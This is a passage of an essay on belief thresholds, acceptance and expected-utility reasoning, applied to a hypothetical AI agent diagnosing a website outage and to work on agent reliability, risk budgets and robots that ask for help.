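| 0.20 | Certainties only | Certainties only |
| 0.40 | "A or B" (0.93) | Certainties only |
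| 0.45 | "A or B" (0.93) | "A or B" (0.93) |
| 0.50 | "A or B" (0.93) | A (0.60) |
| 1.00 | A (0.60) | A (0.60) |

Levi's rule therefore depends on the partition, like the stability and odds rules, but the agent can correct for this by using unequal shares. If the four database faults divide B's original third equally, each has a share of one twelfth and a cut-off of 0.033, while C's cut-off stays at 0.133. The agent then accepts "A or B" however finely it describes the database. To justify these shares, someone must decide that distinguishing the four faults is worth no more in total than ruling out the network.

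With equal shares, a bold agent can accept an answer that it thinks is probably false. Suppose it lists the release's 60 code changes separately, which gives it 62 possibilities. At q = 0.7 the cut-off is about 0.011, and each code change has a credence of 0.01, so the agent rejects all 60. It accepts "B or C" at a credence of 0.40, because ruling out 60 of the 62 possibilities brings a large bonus for information.

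The rule handles the preface paradox better than its rivals do. Suppose again that the agent has a credence of 0.95 in each of 20 independent claims. If every combination of true and false claims gets an equal share and q is 0.4, the agent rejects each combination with five or more errors. It therefore accepts that at least 16 of the 20 claims are true, which has a probability of 0.997. Under the odds rule the agent accepted all 20 claims, and under the stability rule it accepted only that they are not all false. "At least 16 are right" is much closer to what a careful author would say about her book, although it doesn't let her assert any particular claim in it.

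The agent can assert a particular claim if it asks about that claim alone. A yes-or-no question has two possibilities with a share of one half each, so at q = 0.4 the agent rejects either one if its probability is below 0.2. It accepts each of the 20 claims when it considers them separately. For a yes-or-no question, Levi's rule amounts to a threshold of 1 − q/2, which equals 0.75 when q is 0.5. In a lottery with 100 tickets, the agent rules out nothing when asked "Which ticket will win?" but answers no when asked "Will ticket 1 win?" If it stores its answers about every ticket together, it has Kyburg's contradiction again. The rule guarantees closure only within a single question, so a program that pools answers to different questions needs another safeguard.

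Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, objects to treating every combination of possibilities as a potential answer. Suppose the question is what caused an outage. "The release or the database" is relevant, but in Olsson's view a disjunction like this is not in any interesting sense a potential answer. This objection seems less serious for an agent than for a theory of inquiry, since an engineer can use the disjunction to decide which logs to read.

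Levi's notion of acceptance is also more demanding than the Lockean one. As Olsson explains, Levi follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in holding that someone who fully believes a claim sees no serious possibility that it is false, though she may later find reasons to give it up. Levi also wants an agent to use the same settled assumptions in inquiry and in practical decisions. An outage agent that has accepted "A or B" would then ignore the chance of a network fault when deciding whether to delete the network logs.

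An agent that keeps a record of accepted claims needs separate theories for adding and removing them, because evidence will eventually contradict some of them. According to Rott's *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006), Levi uses the value of truth and the value of information to decide what to add to a body of beliefs, but only the value of information to decide what to remove. Rott considers Levi's account of adding beliefs more successful than his account of removing them.

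### Best guesses and assertions

The philosopher Mark Kaplan shares Levi's view that an inquirer wants an account that is both comprehensive and free of error. On his view, a person believes what she would assert in the course of an inquiry. If she decides about each claim separately and adds up the scores, she asserts those that meet a threshold of credence, so she may assert the parts of a conjunction without asserting the whole. But if she has to put forward one account and defend all of it, her choice resembles Levi's, and the account includes everything that follows from it.

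Dorst denies any link between belief and assertion. Someone who hears that there is a 70% chance of rain may well say "I think it will rain", but would not flatly assert that it will. Dorst argues that "I think" in ordinary English reports a best guess, and that people routinely make such guesses on purely statistical evidence. He adds that it sounds odd to say "the dog is probably outside, but I don't think she is".

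Dorst concedes that belief in this sense cannot fill many of the roles philosophers have given it. It does not rule out the alternatives, license flat assertion or supply premises for further reasoning, and it is not closed under conjunction. He assigns all these roles to being sure, which he identifies with a credence of 1, though he allows that what people are sure of varies with context.

This concession limits the derivation's use for AI systems. An agent that accepts a claim treats it as settled, but Dorst's argument supports only guessing that the claim is true. If the outage agent writes "not B1" in its record because the expected score is positive, it can justify labelling the entry a good guess, but the score does not measure whether another program can rely on the entry as a premise.

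### Who sets the values

The 0.75 threshold follows from the assumption that an error is three times as bad as a truth is good. Unless we can justify that ratio, the threshold is as arbitrary as it was before the derivation.

Two agents can therefore have the same evidence and the same credences and still rationally disagree about what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which both have a credence of 0.65 in a claim. An agent with T = 1 and F = 2 has a threshold of 0.667 and suspends judgment, while an agent with T = 2 and F = 3 has a threshold of 0.6 and believes the claim. The claim about the release has about this credence once a test has ruled out the network. James was content to leave the weights to temperament, but that doesn't help much when two programs share a record.

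Most writers at least want a false belief to lose more points than a true one gains. Steinberger (2018), in *Accuracy and epistemic conservatism*, argues that those who derive the rules of belief from truth alone cannot justify even this. Before a fair coin is tossed, it seems obvious that an agent should believe neither that it will land heads nor that it will land tails. But if a true belief gains 3 points (T = 3) and a false one loses 1 (F = 1), believing both is certain to score 2, while believing neither scores 0. Dorst regards this as a reason to reject such weights, because believing both is less accurate than believing neither. Steinberger replies that nobody can say which is more accurate until the weights are fixed, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove.

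One might answer that an agent shouldn't hold beliefs when it knows that one of them must be false, but Steinberger points out that this principle would also rule out the inconsistent beliefs about lotteries and books that the theory permits. It also doesn't help to say that the agent has no evidence favouring heads or tails, because the evidence only fixes its credence at 0.5, and whether that is enough for belief depends on the weights. Easwaran argues that the assumption is just a convention about which attitude to call "belief" and which to call "suspension", but Steinberger rejects this too. He concludes that the theory's defenders must either bring in some value besides truth or accept that any attitude towards the risk of error is permissible.

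Levi is less exposed to this criticism because he never claimed that truth was the only value. According to Olsson, Levi thinks science has its own values, including simplicity, explanatory power and logical strength, and that these do not reduce to moral or economic ones. But Levi's agent needs a value for q and a share for every possibility, so it has more numbers to justify than an agent with a single threshold.

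Dorst answers that the question being asked sets the values of truth and error. In one example, Steve has 480 tickets in a lottery of 1,000, and 520 other people have one each. Asked who will win, most people would say they think Steve will, although he will probably lose. Dorst supposes that the question makes a wrong guess about the winner less serious. If a true belief is worth 1 and the penalty for a wrong guess falls from 2 to 0.923, the threshold for believing "Steve will win" falls from 0.667 to 0.48. The value of correctly believing that he will lose must then be below 0.923, which keeps the threshold for that belief above its credence of 0.52, so nobody believes both. If Steve had only five tickets, the penalty would have to fall below 1/199, and a sensible person would say she had no idea who would win.

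If thresholds can vary with the claim and the context, some choice of thresholds will fit almost any set of beliefs. Dorst acknowledges this problem and replies that the priorities of the inquiry constrain the thresholds. For a software agent, this constraint works only if someone writes the priorities down before the agent calculates its credences. A designer might let the agent name a likely cause when an engineer asks for its best guess, but set a threshold of 0.95 for entering a cause in the incident record. That threshold treats an error in the record as 19 times as bad as a truth is good. If the designer finds that ratio hard to defend, they have reason to reconsider the threshold.

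## Acting on probabilities or on accepted premises

An agent can also choose its actions by expected utility, without accepting any claims. If that always works, the outage agent needs to accept claims to write its reports but not to choose its repairs.

### Jeffrey's case against acceptance

In the early 1950s the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that acceptance depends on values, but concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all.

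Jeffrey's main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample give some probability that the whole batch is free of active virus. The same probability might justify using a batch of ball bearings for roller skates but not using the vaccine, and it might justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis is only about the vaccine's contents, so nobody can work out how bad it would be to accept it wrongly without knowing how the vaccine will be used. If the scientist accepts or rejects it once and for all, the verdict will be wrong for either the physician or the vet. Adopting the strictest standard doesn't help, because that standard is wrong for every less demanding use. Jeffrey's solution is to give both of them the probability and let each decide.

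Rudner objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he counted this objection among several difficulties that might be fatal to his view. He also admitted that the view looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws without adding a degree of confirmation.

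Jeffrey later applied the same idea to evidence in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*. A listener knows that a recording of Shakespeare features either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. Hearing the voice raises her credence that it is Gielgud's from about 0.5 to about 0.9, but she can't put what she heard into a sentence that she fully believes. She has therefore learned from evidence without accepting any statement of it. Jeffrey also denied that an agent needs an exact credence in every claim, and allowed credences to be specified only to within a range.

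### The threshold for an action

Suppose an agent must either act on a claim or do nothing. Let G be the gain from acting if the claim is true, and L the loss from acting if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. With credence p in the claim, the agent should act if

p × G − (1 − p) × L > 0

which is the same as

p > L/(G + L)

This threshold has the same form as the threshold for belief derived from epistemic utility. But here G and L measure practical results, so the threshold can differ between actions even when the claim and the evidence are the same.

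The outage agent has a credence of 0.60 in A, the faulty release. It can undo the release in five minutes and reinstall it afterwards. Undoing it saves an hour of downtime if the release is the cause and wastes five minutes if not. This is worthwhile at any credence above 5/65, or about 0.08, so the agent should go ahead. On average it saves 36 − 2 = 34 minutes.

The agent could instead permanently delete the customer records that the new version has written. Suppose that if the release is the cause, those records are corrupt and deleting them also saves an hour. If it isn't, the company loses good records, which it considers as bad as 1,140 minutes of downtime. The threshold is now 1,140/1,200 = 0.95. At a credence of 0.60, deleting the records would lose the equivalent of 420 minutes on average, so the agent should make the reversible repair but not delete the records.

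Acceptance is a poor guide to action here. An agent that accepted A and used it as a premise would delete the records, while one that refused to act on A until it could accept it would leave the site down. An agent can even have good reason to act on a claim it has rejected. The agent accepts "not C", that the network is not at fault, at a credence of 0.93. But if restarting the router takes two minutes and would save an hour when the network is at fault, the restart is worth trying at any credence in C above about 0.03. The agent's credence in C is 0.07, so the restart is worth trying.

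The agent can make these choices without a precise credence. If it knew only that its credence in A was between 0.4 and 0.8, it would still undo the release and leave the records alone. However, it needs reasonable values for the outcomes. The example assumes that utility is proportional to minutes of downtime, though it may not be.

### When a test is worth its cost

The agent may be able to run a test before acting. The test's value is the expected utility of making the best choice after seeing the result, minus the expected utility of the best choice now. If the agent would make the same choice whatever the result, the test has no value.

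The table shows the most downtime, in minutes, that the outage agent should accept to test whether the release is the cause, with the two repairs treated as separate decisions.

| How often the test is wrong | Before undoing the release | Before deleting the records |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 1% of the time | 1.6 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 10% of the time | 0 | 0 |

Without a test, the agent would leave the records alone and save nothing. With a perfect test, it would delete them only when this saved an hour, which happens 60% of the time, so the test is worth 36 minutes. Before undoing the release, the same test is worth only two minutes, because it can only prevent a five-minute mistake that has a 40% chance of happening. Undoing the release is also itself a test.

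A test that is wrong 10% of the time would not change either decision. A positive result raises the credence in A to 0.93, which is still too low to justify deleting the records, and a negative result lowers it to 0.14, which is still high enough to justify undoing the release. But 0.93 is above the 0.75 threshold for acceptance, so an agent that investigates until it can accept an answer might run the test even though neither result would change what it should do.

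Jeffrey finds a similar calculation in Plato's *Meno*. Meno argues that inquiry cannot succeed, and Socrates answers that people will be better off for trying. If knowledge is valuable enough, inquiry can be rational even when it will probably fail. Jeffrey calculates that if knowledge has a utility of 1,000, a 0.001 chance of success is enough.

### Why an agent might still need premises

The calculations above take for granted that undoing the release will take five minutes and that the agent can reinstall it afterwards, though neither is certain. Ross and Schroeder (2011) argue in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* that agents with limited minds can't avoid relying on uncertain premises in this way.

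In their example, Renzo has twenty minutes to return a rented DVD. An express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. Another train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of skipping his stop, which would mean a $5 fine. The cheaper train costs him $4.50 on average, so he should take the express. Renzo could also allow for a 0.0001 chance that the ticket scanner will reject his ticket and force him to buy another. This doubles the number of situations he has to consider, from two to four, and changes the average costs to $4.5002 for the cheaper train and $3.0003 for the express. If he included every such possibility, he would not decide before the store closed.

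Renzo can't always work out beforehand which possibilities to ignore, either. In that calculation, he would again have to ignore some possibilities or else consider all of them, which is the task he was trying to avoid. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people must automatically treat some uncertain claims as true. They add that we would not need outright belief to guide our actions if we had unlimited cognitive resources.

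Accepting premises also lets an agent stop investigating. Huang (2022), in *A Normative Comparison of Threshold Views Through Computer Simulations*, cites the philosopher Jane Friedman, who holds that it is incoherent to believe an answer while still inquiring into the question, though a very high credence is compatible with further inquiry. An agent without beliefs can also stop once no test within its resources is likely to improve its choice, but to work that out it has to consider every test and every result, which takes time.

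MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief*, thinks that credences are enough for an individual's decisions and that the purpose of belief is to help people coordinate. On this account, to believe a claim is roughly to treat it as something that could serve as a reason. For example, members of a hiring committee may have very different overall opinions of a candidate but still agree to hire her because she is the most highly rated teacher.

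MacFarlane came to appreciate this when PayPal's software blocked a transfer and nobody at the company could tell him why. Forcing the software to reason as people do might have made it less accurate, but without a reason he couldn't tell what to fix. He concludes that it makes sense to attribute beliefs only to agents that reason with others, which would exclude a solitary AI. The outage agent isn't solitary, since engineers will ask why it undid the release. It can answer "the release was the likeliest cause and undoing it was easy", but even that answer treats it as a fact that undoing the release was easy.

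### Accepting for a purpose or by default

Bratman describes context-bound acceptance with a particular kind of agent in mind, one that has limited resources and must coordinate with others and with its own later plans. Such acceptance is neither pretence nor mere supposition. The outage agent could accept "A or B" when assigning work to the release and database teams, but not when deciding whether to delete the network logs.

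Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* describes a lawyer who accepts in court that her client is innocent, although she believes he is guilty. She need not accept it at brunch with friends. A program that stored the premise that he is innocent without recording its purpose could later wrongly treat it as a finding.

Ross and Schroeder instead propose a default. They hold that believing a claim means, at least in part, being automatically disposed to treat it as true in reasoning. The agent doesn't have to decide anew for each task whether to rely on the claim, but it stops relying on it when the harm from being wrong becomes obvious.

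MacFarlane doubts that acting on accepted premises saves much effort. He imagines Sam, who has a 0.99 credence that he can cross a narrow board to reach his lunch. Lunch is worth 1 and going without it is worth −1. If the board crosses a shallow ditch, a fall is also worth −1, so crossing has an expected utility of 0.98 and Sam should cross. If it crosses a deep chasm, a fall is worth −1,000, so crossing has an expected utility of −9.01 and Sam should stay where he is. To know when to drop the premise "I will get across", Sam seems to need the same credences and utilities that he was supposed to avoid using by relying on it. MacFarlane compares him to a parent supervising a teenager's first drive, who must stay as alert as if the parent were driving.

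This objection seems weaker for software, which can use a crude rule to decide when to return to its credences. The outage agent could recalculate from them whenever a command is on a list of irreversible ones, and otherwise rely on its premises. Checking a list takes much less computation than calculating expected utilities, but the agent will still rely on its premises for any dangerous command missing from the list.

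The philosophers Roger Clarke and Daniel Greco propose that belief is certainty within the possibilities an agent takes seriously. In *Assertion, Belief, and Context*, Clarke argues that the same state of mind can therefore count as belief in one context but not in another. While the outage agent assigns work to the two teams, it might disregard the network, and its credence in "A or B" is then 1. When it considers deleting the network logs, it takes C seriously again. Its credence falls to 0.93, so it no longer believes "A or B".

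Within one context, this avoids the problem of improbable conjunctions, as a threshold of 1 does for any finite set of claims. When the context changes, however, the agent's credences change without new evidence, which someone could exploit. The agent would pay 99 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if "A or B" is true, then sell it for 94 cents once it started thinking about the network logs, losing five cents whatever caused the outage. Greco proved in 2013 that agents whose credences shift with practical circumstances are open to such losses. According to Huang, he later accepted this irrationality as an integral part of belief.

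### Do stakes change belief or only action?

Ross and Schroeder describe two versions of a lunch. In both, Sarah has two sandwiches in the fridge that look the same, and Hannah has told her that the one on the right is almond butter and the one on the left is peanut butter. When a friend without allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah gives her the sandwich on the right. When the guest is her nephew, who has a severe peanut allergy, Sarah gives him tuna. Her evidence about the sandwich on the right is the same in both cases.

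On one view, in the second case Sarah doesn't believe that the sandwich is almond butter. Brian Weatherson, Dorit Ganson, and Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath have proposed accounts on which believing a claim means being confident enough to act as if it were true in the relevant choices. Belief therefore requires more confidence when the danger is greater. Jie Gao holds instead that the threshold stays the same and Sarah's confidence falls. Ross and Schroeder think she can keep the belief but stop relying on it.

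In "Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment", Ross and Schroeder object that belief becomes too unstable if the confidence it requires varies with the stakes. Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but she wouldn't bet her life on it to win a penny. If believing it required enough confidence to act on it in every choice she faced, she would stop believing it as soon as someone offered her the bet.

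The account also has trouble with claims that have no practical importance. Hardly anyone's decisions depend on whether Salvador Dalí's moustache was twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long, so any credence in that claim, even 0, is enough for acting as if it were true. Weatherson's 2005 version avoided this by requiring a credence above 0.5. But Ross and Schroeder point out that an agent could still believe that the number of hairs in the left half of the moustache is not divisible by three, that the number in the right half isn't either, and that at least one of the two numbers is. Each claim can have a credence of 2/3, but they can't all be true. In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) calls it a mistake to have identified beliefs with something computed from the outputs of deliberation instead of its inputs.

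Ross and Schroeder also argue that high confidence doesn't commit a person to a claim. Someone who gave a false claim a credence of 0.99 can say she never ruled out that it was false. MacFarlane turns this argument against their account. A gambler might ignore the possibility that a coin will land on its edge to simplify a bet. If the coin does land on its edge, he can also say he never ruled that out. Treating a claim as true to save effort may therefore fall short of believing it.

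A designer has to decide whether stakes should change an entry in a shared record, even without settling what belief is. If they did, an engineer who considered deleting the network logs would strip "A or B" of its accepted status while a colleague still needed it to assign repair work. This is the conflict between Jeffrey's physician and his vet. Leaving the entry alone and checking its credence before each risky use avoids the conflict.

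### A simulation of decisions under time pressure

Huang compared several threshold rules by simulating doctors who had to diagnose a disease before their patients died. Each case had between 5 and 15 possible diseases, each with its own treatment. At every time step the doctor received one piece of evidence, the flip of a coin whose bias depended on the disease. The doctor treated the patients as soon as she believed a diagnosis. The right treatment lowered the risk of death and a wrong one raised it. Waiting also raised the risk, and the case ended after 100 steps.

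The stakes were the number of patients with the same disease, from one to five, and the score was the number expected to survive. Huang ran each type of doctor 3,000 times for each number of possible diseases. Some doctors considered every disease, while others started by discarding all but the most probable ones.

| Diseases considered | Credence needed for belief | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
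| All | 0.9 | Few diseases, especially with high stakes | Many diseases |
| All | Higher with higher stakes, typically 0.85 to 0.95 | Few diseases, especially with low stakes | Many diseases with high stakes |
| The 4 likeliest | 0.9 | Many diseases, especially with high stakes | Few diseases with low stakes |
| The 2 to 6 likeliest, more with higher stakes | 0.9 | Many diseases with low stakes; few with high stakes | Few diseases with low stakes |
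| The 2 to 6 likeliest, more with higher stakes | 1 | Nowhere | Everywhere |

The first four types had similar average scores, but none did best in every situation. When there were few possible diseases, all four types decided quickly, so doctors who considered every disease benefited from their greater accuracy. When there were many, speed mattered more. In difficult cases with low stakes, the doctors who considered the fewest diseases were the least accurate but still scored highest because they acted early.

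The last type of doctor represents the view of Clarke and Greco. These doctors reached no decision in 75% of trials, and in 97% of those with five patients. With one patient they acted in 63% of trials, but their initial list omitted the true disease 38% of the time. Coin flips are an unfair test of this view, as Huang acknowledges, because they rarely rule anything out completely. Some of these doctors became certain only because the computer rounded their credence up to 1. The outage agent can get more decisive evidence, for example by undoing the release.

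Raising the threshold when more patients were at risk also backfired. The doctors who did so were more accurate when they reached a diagnosis, but they failed to reach one so often that their overall accuracy fell. The formula for action thresholds helps to explain this. With five patients instead of one, a correct treatment does five times as much good, and a mistake or a delay does five times as much harm. G and L grow in proportion, so L/(G + L) doesn't change and there is no reason to demand more confidence. In the sandwich case, by contrast, the nephew's allergy raises the possible loss without raising the gain. Huang notes that greater caution might help if errors carried a heavier penalty.

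Huang concludes that a simple threshold rule won't guide action well in every situation, while a rule flexible enough to do so may no longer simplify reasoning. The simulation supports the first claim better than the second, because it left out the effort of remembering and calculating. The simulated doctors also knew every possible disease, how common each one was and how much was at stake, which real agents usually don't know. The 0.9 threshold was arbitrary, and the limit of four diseases came from disputed research on human working memory.

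All the doctors used thresholds, and none maximised expected utility. A doctor who did, and who knew the risks of waiting and of each treatment, would on average have scored at least as well as any of them, because the score was an expected number of survivors. A simulation could test whether premises are worth having only if it included such a doctor and lowered her score for the time she spent calculating.

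## Plans whose steps must all succeed

An agent that approves actions one at a time can approve every step of a plan that will probably fail. Suppose the outage agent has traced the fault to the database and prepared a 20-step repair, with steps such as pausing new writes, restoring last night's backup and reconnecting the servers. The repair works only if every step succeeds, and the agent gives each step a 0.95 chance of success. If the steps fail independently, the repair has a 0.95^20, or about 0.36, chance of working.

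The figure is the same as for 20 independent claims in a report. Unlike those claims, the steps happen in order, so the agent may be able to notice a failure and respond before continuing.

### Limits on a step and limits on a plan

Engineers who plan routes for robots and aircraft distinguish two safety requirements. An individual chance constraint limits the probability that a particular step fails. A joint chance constraint limits the probability that anything in the plan fails:

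Individual: Pr(step i fails) ≤ δi, for each step i

Joint: Pr(at least one step fails) ≤ Δ

The database repair is within a 5% limit on the risk of failure at each step, but it exceeds a 5% limit for the whole plan because the chance that something goes wrong is 64%.

Checking a joint constraint exactly requires the probabilities of combinations of failures, which are hard to calculate. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) replaces the joint constraint with individual constraints whose limits add up to Δ. Meeting these limits guarantees the joint constraint because, as with accepted claims, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual risks, which engineers call the union bound or Boole's inequality. Dividing a 5% limit equally among 20 steps allows each step a risk of 0.25%.

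A planner could instead put a large penalty on failure and maximise expected utility. Ono and colleagues object that this cannot guarantee any limit on the probability of failure, because a big enough reward will outweigh the penalty. This is not a defect if the penalty correctly reflects how bad failure is. An explicit limit is more useful when nobody can say how large the penalty should be, or when a customer has asked for a specific level of reliability.

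### Spending the risk budget

A plan can divide its risk budget unequally among its steps. Ono and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who wants the fastest route with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall shortens the route at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver leaves a narrow margin at the corner and a wide one elsewhere. Ono and colleagues call this risk allocation, and their planner chooses the route and the allocation together.

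The outage agent can do the same with its checks. Suppose each of the 20 steps starts with a 5% risk. Each halving of that risk takes one minute of extra checking for 18 of the steps and ten minutes for the other two. Bringing every step down to 0.25% would take about 164 minutes. The quickest way to meet the same 5% budget is to allow each step risk in proportion to the time each halving takes, which gives 0.13% to each of the 18 easy steps and 1.3% to each of the two hard ones. This takes about 133 minutes, roughly half an hour less.

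The union bound is exact if no two steps can fail together. If the 20 steps fail independently at 0.25% each, the true risk is 4.88%, so the agent uses nearly all of its risk budget. If the steps all fail together or not at all, the true risk is 0.25%, and the agent uses only a twentieth of its budget. Ono and colleagues think steps seldom fail together in most practical problems, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle usually doesn't hit another.

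Adding up the risks at each step can overstate the total when a planner checks the same danger many times. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of drifting into a wall, and its planner checks 100 points along that wall. A robot that is too close at one point will probably be too close at the next, so each point may have a risk near 1%, and the sum comes close to 100%. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) criticises the "extreme conservativeness" of adding up risks along a path. It recommends simulating whole paths and counting how many end in a collision, which automatically accounts for dependence between points.

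Simulation needs a realistic model of what can go wrong, and many runs if failures are rare. Adding up risks is simpler, and engineers still do it. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) adds up risks and reduces the excess caution this causes by moving risk between points. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) also divides a total risk among separate constraints.

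### Catching failures and retrying

Few steps in a software repair are 99.75% reliable at the first attempt. The agent can make up some of the difference by checking each step and repeating it if it failed. If it catches 80% of failures and retries once, each step's chance of success becomes

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

and the chance for the whole plan rises from 0.36 to 0.988^20, or about 0.79. The table compares this with other arrangements.

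| After a step fails, the agent … | Each step succeeds | All 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| does nothing | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| catches 80% of failures and retries once, but half of the retries fail | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| catches 80% of failures and retries once | 0.988 | 0.79 |
| catches 80% of failures and retries as often as necessary | 0.990 | 0.81 |
| catches every failure and retries once | 0.9975 | 0.95 |

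Better detection helps much more than extra retries. With 80% detection, even unlimited retries raise the plan's chance of success only to 0.81, because one failure in five goes unnoticed. With perfect detection, a single retry is enough to meet the 5% budget. The figures assume that a failed step does no lasting harm, so they don't apply to a step that deletes the only copy of a file.

For current agents, 80% may be optimistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from a first mistake. In the paper's simple model, long-run success depends mainly on how often agents recover from the errors they detect.

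### Assumptions that every step shares

All of these calculations treat the steps as independent, but the steps of a plan often depend on the same assumption. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.95 that last night's backup is complete. If the backup is complete, each of the 20 steps has a 0.9975 chance of success. If it isn't, they all fail. The repair then works with probability 0.95 × 0.9975^20, or about 0.90.

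Multiplying the steps' chances can overestimate or underestimate this figure. An agent that has rehearsed each step with a good backup will raise 0.9975 to the 20th power and get 0.95, which is too high because it leaves out the doubt about the backup. An agent that includes the doubt in every step will give each one a chance of about 0.948 and get 0.34, which is far too low because it counts the same doubt 20 times.

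The correct method is to count the assumption once, then estimate each step's chance of success given that the assumption holds and the earlier steps have succeeded. Here the risk of an incomplete backup alone takes up the whole 5% allowed for failure, so executing the steps more carefully can't bring the plan within the limit. Retrying doesn't help, because the agent would restore the same incomplete backup. The agent's checks may also depend on the same assumption. For example, if it compares the restored database with the backup, the two will match whether or not the backup is complete. Testing the backup before starting would help more than any further check on the steps.

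Good calibration at each step isn't enough to determine how likely the whole plan is to succeed, because it leaves open how errors at different steps are related. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show this with a counterexample in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They also recorded four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Some agents became overconfident late in a task, but averages over all the steps hid this.

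### A robot that asks for help

A planner can obtain a joint guarantee without estimating how its errors are related, if it calibrates on whole plans. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did this with KnowNo, an early system for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. At each step, KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model proposes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
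2. The model's token probabilities give each option a score.
3. The system discards every option whose score is below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Someone might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the robot can't rule out either bowl, it asks which one the person means.

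KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios, labelled the correct action in each and recorded the model's score for that action. For a target of 85%, they chose a threshold that slightly more than 85% of these scores passed. The scores therefore don't have to be calibrated probabilities. If the model is poor at recognising correct actions, the threshold will be low, more options will pass it and the robot will ask for help more often.

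This procedure assumes that the cases are independent draws from the same source. The steps of one plan are not independent, because what the robot sees at each step depends on what it did before. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole sequence of steps as one case and give it the lowest score that any of its correct actions received. If that score passes the threshold, every correct action in the sequence passes too. For a target of 75%, they choose a threshold that slightly more than 75% of the calibration sequences pass. When the robot applies this threshold at every step of a new task, the correct action will pass at every step in at least 75% of new tasks, however the errors at different steps are related.

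In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to a person's preferences, but its model had information about only some of those preferences. The target success rate was 75%. The robot planned correctly in 76% of 50 trials and completed the task in 74%, but it asked for help in 92%. Without help, it completed 38%. A simpler method, which kept adding options until their combined probability reached a set level, succeeded about as often but asked for help in every trial.

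The guarantee covers the choice of actions but not the arm's ability to carry them out, which is why the robot could complete fewer tasks than it planned correctly. The guarantee requires that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, that the person answers truthfully and that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. An agent that handles website outages would often fail to meet the last condition, since a new version of the website can fail in ways that earlier versions did not.

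Later work has tried to reduce how often planners ask for help. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) keeps the calibration over whole sequences but first trains the model to produce shorter lists of options. The training penalises the model when both the correct action and the strongest wrong action would be on the list. The system recalibrates after training, so the guarantee still holds. In simulated household-style tasks, the trained planners asked for help less often than planners trained by other methods.

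### Do agents' errors multiply?

If an agent completes each step with probability p, independently, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate the longest task an agent can complete with a given success rate s:

number of steps ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

If the whole plan must have at least a 50% chance of success (s = 0.5), an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step can manage about 69 steps. Halving its error rate to 0.5% doubles this to about 138. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore greatly increase the length of the tasks an agent can complete.

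Most real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long it would take a person. The best-known data come from the research organisation METR. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

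Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that these data fit a constant failure rate, the continuous-time equivalent of p^n. Each agent would then have a half-life, so one that completed half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. A constant failure rate also implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, this predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

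Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. A new analysis had fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to rise or fall, and for every model the fitted rate fell as the task went on. With a typical value for AI agents, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete about 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant rate. But it would be less reliable on short tasks. The longest task it could complete 99% of the time would take a person about 3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant rate. Ord warns that another curve fits slightly better and makes that longest task 20 times as long. The data are therefore a poor guide to which tasks agents can complete with the high reliability that much useful work requires.

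A falling failure rate doesn't show that agents become more reliable during a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 0.9 chance of getting through each hour on half of all tasks, and a 0.1 chance on the other half. It will complete 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, so its failure rate seems to fall, even though it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of the shape METR uses are always compatible with a failure rate that rises within each task.

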